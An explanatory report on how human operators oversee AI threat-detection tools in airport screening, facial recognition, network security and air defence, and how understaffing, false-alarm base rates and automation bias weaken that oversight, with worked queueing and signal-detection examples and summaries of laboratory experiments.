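# Human oversight of AI in high-stakes security work: understaffing, over-reliance and automation bias

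## What the operator of a security AI does, and how oversight fails

Airports, police forces, schools, companies and armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out possible threats from more material than their staff could examine unaided. The software marks a suitcase, a face in a crowd, a login or a radar track, and a person, called the operator, decides what to do about it. The operator reviews the AI system's output and can accept, reject or override it. Software that recommends an identification or an action but leaves the decision to a person is called a decision-support system. Organisations rely on the operator to catch its mistakes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have known for decades that operators often miss these mistakes, and in fairly regular ways.

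### Four jobs

At an airport checkpoint the operator is a screener, who looks at X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives and bombs. On newer machines, detection software draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. Many airports give the screener 15 seconds per image, according to *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022). After an alarm, screeners in some countries judge on screen whether the framed area is harmless, according to *Science & Security* (2019), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA. Elsewhere, staff send every flagged bag straight to a hand search and a test for traces of explosive.

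In live facial recognition, cameras compare each passing face with a watchlist. When the software finds a likely match, a police officer compares the two pictures and decides whether they show the same person, according to the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), nobody may act on an alert alone, and the operator records each decision in the software. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes an alert in Victoria, central London, after which officers stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned restrictions a court had imposed on him, so his release does not show that the match was mistaken. For searches after a crime, the Metropolitan Police use software that returns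 a ranked list of candidates with similarity scores, and a trained user decides whether any of them is a viable match.

In a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's computer networks, analysts triage alerts about unusual logins or suspicious files. An analyst opens an alert, checks related records, and either closes it as harmless or passes it on for investigation.

The crew of an air-defence battery watches radar tracks, which the system can label as friendly, unknown or hostile based on their position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification signal. The crew has to decide, sometimes very quickly, whether to fire. A targeting crew does similar work when software recommends objects to strike.

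These operators differ in how much of the evidence they see. The X-ray screener sees every bag, flagged or not, and so has some chance of spotting a bomb that the software missed. Live facial recognition software blurs the faces of people it does not match and immediately deletes their biometric data, so the officer at the screen can reject a wrong match but has no way to recover a missed one.

### Approving an action and supervising a machine

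Human oversight takes two main forms. In engineers' terms, an operator "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while an operator "on the loop" supervises a system that acts by itself unless the operator stops it.

A single weapon can have both forms of oversight. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's Aegis. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system ranks the threatening targets and the crew must launch the missile. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its set parameters, and the crew can only halt the engagement. Aegis has equivalent settings. If an operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, the action waits under approval but goes ahead under supervision. To stop a mistake under supervision, the operator has to notice it, judge it and intervene before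 the machine finishes.

Human approval can weaken as a safeguard over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in cyber defence, describes a drift from approving actions to monitoring a stream of them, and finally to reading a summary afterwards. When software can repair a security flaw in seconds, waiting for human approval slows the repair, which gives the organisation a reason to remove the approval step. A person who watches a system that is nearly always right also gradually stops checking it. The paper bases this account on earlier research and does not measure the drift itself. Still, a recorded approval is weak evidence that anyone checked. In some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents of 2003, an operator had confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the same point about engineering work, where a record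 of human acceptance does not establish that the accepted item is correct.

### The machine's errors and the operator's

A false positive occurs when the system flags a threat or a match that isn't there, and a false negative occurs when it misses one that is. Whoever sets up the system can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In facial recognition, they do this by setting a threshold, the degree of similarity at which the software raises an alert. Lowering the threshold finds more wanted people but also wrongly flags more passers-by. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a British testing institute, examined the algorithm used by two police forces. At the settings those forces use, the software had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the chance of wrongly flagging a person was at worst 1 in 6,000.

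Each machine error can lead to a matching human error. An operator makes a commission error by acting on wrong output, for instance by treating a false positive as real, and an omission error by failing to act because the system gave no alert.

Suppose X-ray software draws a red frame around a harmless kettle. If the screener accepts the alarm and reports a bomb, that is a commission error, and the passenger loses some time. The software then misses a bomb inside a notebook computer. If the screener clears the bag because there is no frame, that is an omission error, and the bomb goes on board.

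Huegli and colleagues simulated this situation with professional screeners from an international airport and analysed the results of 98 of them. Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb built into an electronic device. Two of the groups worked with alarms, which put red frames around 12 of the bombs and 34 harmless items. One of these groups saw the devices in separate trays, and the other saw them inside packed bags, where they are harder to inspect.

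| What the software did | The screener's mistake | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a harmless item | Accepted the alarm (commission error) | 13% | 8% |
| Missed a bomb | Cleared the item (omission error) | 60% | 82% |
| Flagged a real bomb | Dismissed the alarm | 42% | 54% |

The screeners rarely accepted false alarms, but they also dismissed about half of the correct ones, and screener and software together found fewer bombs than the software had flagged by itself. The screeners also let most of the unflagged bombs through. Huegli and colleagues attribute those misses to over-reliance on the software. That is plausible but hard to separate from the difficulty of the task, since a screener may study an unflagged notebook carefully and still miss the bomb. The experiment had no group that searched packed bags without software, so it cannot show how many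 of the 82% an unaided screener would have caught.

Prevalence and positive predictive value help to explain why people dismiss correct alarms. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real threats or true matches. In the experiment, this was 16 in 384, or about 4%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which was 12 in 46, or about a quarter. Bombs are far rarer at a real checkpoint, so almost every alarm there is false. Alert fatigue, also called the cry-wolf effect, is the slower or weaker response that develops after many false alerts.

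### Bias, complacency, distrust and obedience

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even against contrary evidence. An example is a screener who notices odd wiring in a notebook but clears it because the software drew no frame around it. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because one assumes it is working well, as when a screener only glances at bags without a frame. Both may let the same bomb through, which is one reason writers often conflate the terms. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) traces both to excessive trust in the technology. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), a much-cited review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treats complacency as a matter of attention, in which people look less at whatever the machine is already monitoring.

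To isolate automation bias, researchers need to know what the operator thought before seeing the machine's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes a measure from an earlier medical review that counts the cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. An ordinary error count combines these cases with those where the person would have been wrong anyway.

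Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting or ignoring correct output. Researchers who run experiments with algorithms often call it algorithm aversion. Human factors researchers also call relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews this work and notes that false alarms often cause disuse. An operator can over-rely and under-rely on a system in one shift, as the airport screeners did. Telling staff at that checkpoint to trust the machine less would therefore be poor advice. It might help them find bombs the machine didn't flag, but it would probably lead them to dismiss even more correct alarms.

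Following the machine is not always a fault. Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) gave a detection aid to 15 certified screeners and 15 students. The certified screeners followed it more than the students did, both when it reported a weapon and when it reported none, although the two groups rated their trust in it about equally. The researchers had designed the aid never to miss a weapon, so anyone who followed it when it reported none was right to do so.

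That definition leaves open why the operator relies too much on the system, and the reason may be orders rather than psychology. If a checkpoint requires a search of every flagged bag, an employee who forwards a harmless one is following a procedure, and whoever wrote it has already made the judgement. Such a rule can be sound. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested screeners at two international airports and found that automatic referral detected more explosives than letting screeners resolve alarms on screen, with slightly more false alarms. Huegli and colleagues also recommend automatic referral. The extra false alarms are tolerable because each leads only to a bag search. A similar rule that led directly to an arrest or a missile launch would need a far more accurate system, and training in critical thinking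 would not help an operator whose orders leave nothing to decide.

### Does the bias persist with newer AI?

Much of the classic research concerns cockpit instruments and alarms that contained no AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks for policymakers, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has grown since January 2025. In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people checked annotations labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong annotation when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

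The *Report* is more cautious about how large the effect is and how long it lasts. Both appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. Its AI examples come from annotation, medical diagnosis and writing, so they give reason to expect the same bias in a police officer or network analyst, but they don't show how strong it would be. The finding about effort seems the most likely to apply to security work, because rejecting an alert there often means opening more records or writing down a reason.

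### Where the causes lie

Kahn and colleagues divide the causes of automation bias into three levels: user, technical design and organisation. The user level covers a person's knowledge, experience and familiarity with the technology, and their confidence in themselves and in the system. Technical design covers how the system works, its interface and the feedback it gives. The organisation level covers the rules and habits that govern its use, including doctrine, procedures, certification and stated priorities. Their case studies are Tesla's driver assistance for the user level, Airbus and Boeing cockpits for technical design, and Patriot and Aegis for the organisation level.

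Training belongs to two of these levels. The organisation decides what to teach and how often to test it, and this affects what the user understands. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users because they found that misunderstanding contributed to the accidents they studied. That is sensible, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* reports that Parasuraman and Manzey, in their review, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training alone does not prevent it.

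Staffing and management are organisation-level factors, and managers' choices affect the operator's work in ways that are easy to mistake for personal failings. British Transport Police acknowledge this in their policy. A watchlist that is too large may produce more alerts than the available staff can handle, and a busier station may bring both more false alerts and more missed matches. The officer at the screen normally does not choose the watchlist, the location or the number of colleagues on duty.

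Kahn and colleagues note that workload, time constraints, task difficulty and stress can make automation bias worse or sometimes reduce it, but they treat these factors as beyond the scope of their paper. That is a serious gap for the study of understaffing, which affects operators mainly by giving them more work and less time. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, findings on time pressure conflict and may depend on the task. Researchers usually link automation bias to multitasking, but they have also observed it in people with a single task, perhaps because the machine's output was hard to verify. An operator with too many alerts may also approve wrong ones without any automation bias, because there was no time to check them.

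## Models of why thin staffing turns checking into approval

A few numbers determine how quickly operators run out of time. In a hypothetical example, an AI system examines 1,000,000 items a day, such as bags, faces or log entries, and 100 of them are threats. The system catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items.

### The invented example

The system produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, 10,094 in all. Its positive predictive value is 95 ÷ 10,094, or about 0.94%, so roughly one alert in 106 is real. It raises no alert on the other 989,906 items, five of which are threats.

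Suppose the organisation employs 100 operators, each with six hours a day for alerts. They have about 3.6 minutes per alert. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, checking every alert would take about 1,682 hours a day, but the operators have only 600. The organisation would need 281 operators to check them all. If it halved its staff, each alert would get less than two minutes.

| | 100 operators | 50 operators |
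|---|---|---|
| Working hours per day | 600 | 300 |
| Minutes available per alert | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Ten-minute checks they can complete | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| True alerts among those, if they choose at random | 34 | 17 |
| Alerts left without a proper check | 6,494 | 8,294 |

The operators still have to close or approve the alerts in the last row. With 100 operators, about 61 of these alerts are true and 6,433 are false. Closing them all unread would dismiss 61 real threats, while approving them all unread would produce 6,433 commission errors. Operators will probably choose whichever takes less effort. Approval is quicker if closing an alert requires a written reason, but dismissal is quicker if approval means calling a colleague to search a bag. Either way, the log records a human decision for every alert, including those nobody read.

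If operators dismiss a share *d* of the true alerts, the joint detection rate of software and staff is 0.95 × (1 − *d*). The rate is highest, at 95%, when operators dismiss no true alerts, because the five unflagged threats never reach them. If operators properly check a random selection and close the rest unchecked, the joint rate is about 34% with 100 operators and 17% with 50. By the same formula, the airport screeners who inspected devices in trays cut their software's detection rate from 75% to about 44% by dismissing correct alarms. That figure excludes any unflagged bombs they spotted themselves.

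When operators dismiss many true alerts, better software helps little. At *d* = 0.5, raising the software's detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch two more threats a day, while reducing *d* to 0.4 would catch between nine and ten more.

Real operators don't give every alert the same time, so the example is somewhat harsh. If they first spend one minute on each alert, that takes 168 hours and leaves 100 operators with enough time for about 2,590 full checks, a quarter of all alerts. The team can cope if a quick look can safely clear three false alerts out of four. With 50 operators, there is time for only about 790 full checks, so the quick look would have to clear more than nine alerts in ten. Staff cuts therefore reduce the time for full checks by a much larger proportion than they reduce headcount.

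### Why the queue keeps growing

According to queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, operators can never catch up if alerts keep arriving faster than they can finish them. The backlog grows by the difference every day. In the example, 10,094 alerts arrive each day and 100 operators complete 3,600 proper checks, so the backlog grows by 6,494 a day. After a week it is about 45,000, and if alerts are handled in order, a new one will wait nearly 13 days. With 50 operators the wait would be about 32 days.

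Real backlogs rarely grow this long, because operators shorten their checks, managers close old alerts in bulk, or the software acts without waiting for review. In live facial recognition, old alerts lapse because the person on the screen has walked away. A team may keep up with its alerts because it has stopped checking them, so a short queue is little evidence of good decisions.

Matching staff to the average workload isn't enough either, because alerts arrive in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with one operator and random arrivals and checking times, the average wait is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) times the average length of a check, where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. If checks average ten minutes and the operator is busy 80% of the time, alerts wait 40 minutes on average. At 95%, they wait more than three hours. Large teams that share a queue do better, but their waits also climb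 steeply as they approach full capacity. The 281 operators in the example are a bare minimum, because they would be busy 99.8% of the time.

### Why more staff would still face mostly false alerts

Even a fully staffed team in the example would see about 105 false alerts for each true one. The reason lies in a formula known as Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the prevalence, *H* the share of threats that the software flags and *F* the share of harmless items that it flags, then:

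Positive predictive value = *pH* ÷ [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

When threats are rare, *p* is tiny and 1 − *p* is almost 1, so false alerts dominate the result. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the threat is.

Axelsson applied this to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events, two of them hostile. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real. But if it catches every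 intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, the officer receives about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real.

Axelsson thought that an officer who mostly saw false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even with enough time to investigate them. He had little direct evidence for this psychological claim. He noted that nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms a network security officer would tolerate, so he relied on research from settings such as power stations and paper mills. He believed that most operators in those settings would have lost faith in a device long before half its alarms were false.

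He then compared his requirement with published tests of detectors. Several produced false alarms at ten to 1,000 times the rate he considered acceptable, though the best came close to meeting it. Those products are long obsolete, but faster software does not remove the problem. As a network generates more harmless events, its detector needs a lower false alarm rate to keep the number of false alarms from rising. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited the argument and called for researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as true positives.

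*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for an organisation, since acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. Waiting can make sense if further signals will help to distinguish an intruder from an ordinary user, but it would be little use at a checkpoint, where the passenger is about to board.

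Because threats are rare, the absence of an alert also looks very reliable. In the example, an item without an alert is harmless 99.9995% of the time. An operator could ignore unflagged items for years and seldom have reason to regret it, even though five threats a day get through.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory separates two causes of error. The observer may be unable to tell threats from harmless items, or may require too much or too little evidence before calling something a threat. In the theory, threats produce more evidence on average than harmless items, but the two groups overlap because some harmless items look like threats, as a tangle of cables can resemble a bomb. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The decision threshold is the amount of evidence at which the observer says "threat".

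Researchers can calculate sensitivity from the observer's hit rate, *H*, and false-alarm rate, *F*. The standard version assumes that the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity is then z(*H*) − z(*F*), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For the invented software, it is 1.64 − (−2.33), or about 3.97.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but leaves sensitivity unchanged. Suppose the organisation raises the threshold until the software wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless items. Under the bell-curve assumption, the software now catches 81 threats instead of 95 and raises 1,000 false alerts instead of 9,999. Checking all the alerts properly takes 180 hours, which even 50 operators can manage. If those checks are accurate, the organisation finds 81 threats a day. At the old threshold, 100 operators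 who checked alerts at random found 34. However, nobody checks unflagged items, and these now include 19 threats instead of five.

This result favours setting the threshold to suit the available staff, but the exact figures depend on the shape of the curves, which organisations should estimate from their own data before adopting the idea. A manager may also find it harder to defend 19 threats that the software missed than 61 that tired employees dismissed, even when the first arrangement is safer.

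The operator is a second detector, with their own sensitivity and threshold. Thin staffing should lower their sensitivity, because less time per alert means less evidence. Low positive predictive value should affect their threshold. If there are 105 false alerts for each true one and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an operator who wants to minimise harm should accept an alert only when the evidence from their own check is more than 105 times as likely under a real threat as under a false alert. This operator will dismiss many real threats without being careless. But if dismissing a real threat is 105 times as harmful as accepting a false alert, evidence that barely favours a threat is enough.

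Employers influence this threshold through what they punish. A supervisor who complains about every needless search but never hears about missed weapons encourages staff to dismiss alerts. Giving operators more time for each check would not fully correct this, because an operator might see the weapon more clearly and still decide that the evidence did not justify a search.

### Bainbridge and the work that automation leaves behind

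The models so far treat an operator's skill as fixed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation erodes the operator skill it depends on. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument begins with the designer, who regards people as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. These tasks usually include watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

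Taking over from automation requires skill and knowledge, which fade without use. After a long period of watching, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. The equivalent in security would be a screener who has rarely searched an image without red frames.

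An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that manual plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called in suddenly has to decide with little information. In the invented example, an analyst with 3.6 minutes per alert must understand an unfamiliar user or computer each time.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where little happened for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an alarm, but someone must still notice when the alarm fails. She observed that making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

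An organisation installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. If the computer uses more information than anyone could follow in the time available, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called checking decisions under these conditions "an impossible task".

She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have the least practice at handling failure. Organizations usually budget the opposite way, treating a system's reliability as a reason to employ fewer and less qualified staff. Her paper argues from earlier studies and includes no new measurements, and its argument fits some security work better than other work. She accepted that frequent alarms give operators experience. An analyst who handles 100 alerts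 a day gets plenty of practice, but if 99 of them are false, most of it is in closing alerts. The half-hour limit applies better to monitoring unflagged items than to working through a busy alert queue.

### Misuse, disuse and the manager's part

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classified these problems. "Use" means choosing to switch automation on or off, "misuse" means relying on it too much, and "disuse" means relying on it too little. They added "abuse" for cases where designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without proper regard for its effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the technology.

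Abuse in this sense can cause the other two failures. A manager might install the detector from the invented example and cut the team to 50 because the software now does the searching. The many false alerts then encourage disuse, and the lack of time encourages misuse. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on alarms whose designers ignored the base rate when balancing false alarms against missed events. Bainbridge described a more direct form of disuse at one automated plant, where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

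*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) examines how operators choose between using automation and doing the work by hand. They may not realize they have both options, or may misjudge how useful each one is. Thin staffing adds a simpler problem, because operators without time for a manual check have no real alternative to the software's answer, and teaching them to choose better would change little.

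Parasuraman and Riley's classification helps assign responsibility but allows only loose predictions. They said that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much it is hard to predict who will use automation and when.

### How attention drifts away from a reliable machine

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) gives a more specific account, which explains complacency and automation bias through attention.

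1. The operator has several tasks at once and cannot attend fully to all of them. The system's past reliability, the person's attitude to automation and the workload influence how they divide their attention.
2. Tasks that the operator must do by hand demand visible action, so attention moves towards them and away from whatever the machine already handles.
3. While the machine is right, the reduced checking has no bad consequences and saves effort. The operator learns that it is safe and checks still less.
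4. The machine makes an error. An operator who has not looked at the underlying information misses the event or follows the wrong advice. The same can happen to someone who looked at the contrary evidence but did not take it in.
5. If the operator discovers the error, trust falls and checking may recover, at least for a while.

Because real threats are rare, the third step is especially powerful in security work. In the invented example, an operator who closes an alert unread is right 99 times in 100, and one who ignores an unflagged item is right almost every time. The fifth step may hardly ever happen, because nobody tells an operator about a threat that passed unnoticed.

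In the model, thin staffing can also lead to errors by giving people competing tasks. If a police force removes the colleague who used to answer the radio, the officer at the facial recognition screen has to answer it too, even if the number of alerts stays the same. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had multiple tasks, so a manager who counts only alerts per officer will underestimate the load.

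*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) had already simulated the decline with a network of simple connected units. The simulation reproduced several known results, including the improvement when the operator regains control from time to time. A fairly simple mechanism could therefore account for those results, though the simulation can't establish that people's minds work that way.

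### When checking less is the right decision

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missed signals, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". They argued that looking at one thing means neglecting another, so an operator should rarely check a system that rarely fails. Even an operator who schedules checks perfectly will then miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency, and researchers need a normative standard, a calculation of how often the operator ought to have checked, before they can call an operator complacent.

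The invented example shows how such a standard might work. Suppose a check always shows whether an item is a threat. Checking a random alert is worthwhile if missing a threat is worse than spending the time on 106 checks, because one alert in 106 is real. Checking a random unflagged item is worthwhile only if missing a threat is worse than spending the time on about 198,000 checks, or 33,000 hours of work. Checking one day's unflagged items would occupy all 100 operators for 275 days. Ignoring nearly all of them is probably the best policy, even though they include five threats, and blaming an operator for missing one of those five would be unfair.

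This objection is persuasive, but the answer depends on whose harms are counted. An operator with a target for closed alerts faces the consequences of working slowly the same afternoon, while other people suffer from a missed bomb or a wrongful arrest. Skipping the check may be optimal for the employee and terrible for the public, and the employer created that difference when it set the target. Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance also quotes, describes operators as weighing the lower workload against the perceived risk of a failure. She would drop the word "complacency" and ask how people perceive and tolerate risk.

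*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to calculate the missing standard. It works out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, and assigns a penalty to departures from it. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which is at odds with the intuition that a reliable system needs less checking. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model indicated that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in ways that incurred larger penalties. Some of what researchers call complacency may be a real departure from good practice, if the model sets the penalties correctly.

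### What experiments can test

These models make different predictions about what would help. A researcher can test them by changing one condition while keeping the others fixed.

| Model | What to change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | Time available, from too little to ample | Unread decisions disappear once capacity comfortably exceeds the workload |
| Base rates, as in Axelsson | Share of alerts that are true | Operators dismiss more true alerts as the share falls, even with ample time |
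| Signal detection | Time per alert, then the penalty for each error | Less time lowers sensitivity; penalties move the threshold |
| Bainbridge | Regular practice without the software | Operators without practice do worse when the software fails |
| Parasuraman and Manzey | A second task, with the alerts unchanged | Operators look at the underlying evidence less and miss more software errors |
| Moray and Inagaki | The cost of looking and of missing a failure | Sensible operators check more as misses become costlier, and only a shortfall from the calculated optimum counts as complacency |

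Comparing well-staffed and understaffed workplaces can't separate these explanations, because cutting staff changes time, tasks and practice together. Error counts alone can't separate them in the laboratory either, so experimenters also need to record which images or files participants opened and for how long. If participants never opened the evidence, the cause is time or attention, whereas if they studied it and still dismissed a real threat, the cause is more likely their sensitivity or threshold.

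## Laboratory experiments on workload, reliability and reliance

Most of the experiments that established automation complacency and automation bias used a flight simulator on a desktop computer. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two such experiments, with 40 participants in all. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions and corrected those it detected. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

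### Constant and changing reliability

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments. Each of 24 adults worked through twelve ten-minute blocks, with 16 malfunctions in every block. In one condition the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of these participants, and nine for the other half. In the other condition it alternated between catching 14 and catching nine from one block to the next. When the software missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

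The two conditions produced similar results in the first ten minutes. After that, people whose automation varied in reliability did better in every block, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the software missed. People whose automation had constant reliability stayed at a low level until the researchers switched it off for the last 20 minutes, when they improved but didn't catch up. The two groups had been equally good at spotting malfunctions by hand, and they did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so neither skill nor a shift of effort between tasks explains the gap.

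When the software's reliability was constant, people seem to have become about as complacent whether it missed two malfunctions per block (an eighth of them) or seven (almost half). The experiment detected no difference between these subgroups, but they were small, so it could have missed a modest one. The researchers attribute the result to people forming an early, fixed view of a machine that always behaves the same way. A security operator who works for months with one detector at one setting is in much the same position.

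Moray and Inagaki's objection, that an operator should rarely check a machine that rarely fails, has less force here. Participants whose automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes had good reason to check the gauges. But although the researchers warned everyone that the automation was not completely reliable, they also told them to focus on tracking and fuel, so some of the neglect may have come from following instructions.

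### What the extra tasks imply for staffing

Some participants in the 1993 study only had to monitor the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability was constant or changing. This fits the attention model, in which manual tasks draw people's attention away from whatever the machine handles.

This is the early result most relevant to understaffing. The same kind of software, failing in the same way, caused almost no trouble unless people had other work to do. This supports the prediction that operators who take over a departed colleague's duties will miss more threats, even if the number of alerts stays the same. It also suggests that a manager who blames missed threats on the screener's character or training may be wrong about the cause.

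Adding tasks in a laboratory differs from cutting staff. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared one task with three, so their result cannot show how much extra work an operator can take on before monitoring suffers. They also added tasks of different kinds, whereas a security operations centre that loses half its analysts mainly gives the rest more alerts of the same kind. The remaining analysts then have less time for each alert, and the experiments did not vary time per alert.

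Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, compared students working alone with students in two-person crews, and the crews made no fewer omission or commission errors. The second student had arithmetic problems to solve as well as instruments to watch, so the experiment did not test whether a colleague with no other task would help.

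### Skitka's comparison with unaided participants

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had an aid with people who never had one. In the NASA report *Automation*, Skitka describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a target with a joystick throughout and responded to 100 events, by pressing a radio button when they passed a point on the map or resetting a gauge that had entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do.

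The aid stayed silent on six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Skitka told participants that the aid could fail in both ways and that the instruments were always right. Participants could check the aid just by glancing at another part of the screen.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while those without one missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but her reported average implies 59%. Aided participants also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one person rejected all six, and nearly a quarter of the group followed every one.

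The aided group nevertheless scored higher overall. Skitka reports scores for all 100 events and for the 88 on which the aid was right, so the scores for the other 12 can be found by subtraction.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Users of the aid gave about six fewer correct responses on the twelve bad events and about 11 more on the others. The aid would do more harm than good only if a mistake on a bad event mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as a mistake on any other event. That is quite possible in security work, because an attacker may design a bomb or an intrusion to get past the software.

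Accounts of the experiment can make its results look worse than they were. The 1999 abstract states that people without an aid outperformed those with a "very but not perfectly" reliable one, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but not overall. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the disparity "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

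Participants underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions. The aid announced 94% of events and its instructions were right 94% of the time, but participants put both figures at about 82% or slightly lower. Those who said the aid let them hand over responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). However, they answered after the flights, so some of them may have been explaining mistakes they had already noticed.

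### False alarms and misses damage reliance differently

Parasuraman's software failed only by missing malfunctions, while Skitka's participants all used an aid that both missed events and gave false alerts. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Their participants flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. One group had no aid for detecting system failures, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable. The researchers set one of the unreliable aids to a low threshold, so that it gave false alerts, and the other to a high threshold, so that it missed failures. They also tracked where participants looked.

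Researchers in this area distinguish "compliance", which means acting when the system gives an alert, from "reliance" in a narrow sense, which means continuing other work when it gives none. In two drone experiments with low-reliability aids, Dixon and Wickens found that false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks.

After many false alarms, operators respond to alerts late or ignore them because an alert is weak evidence of a problem. If the system has often missed problems, the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) explain in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that operators then keep checking the raw data themselves, which takes their attention away from their other tasks.

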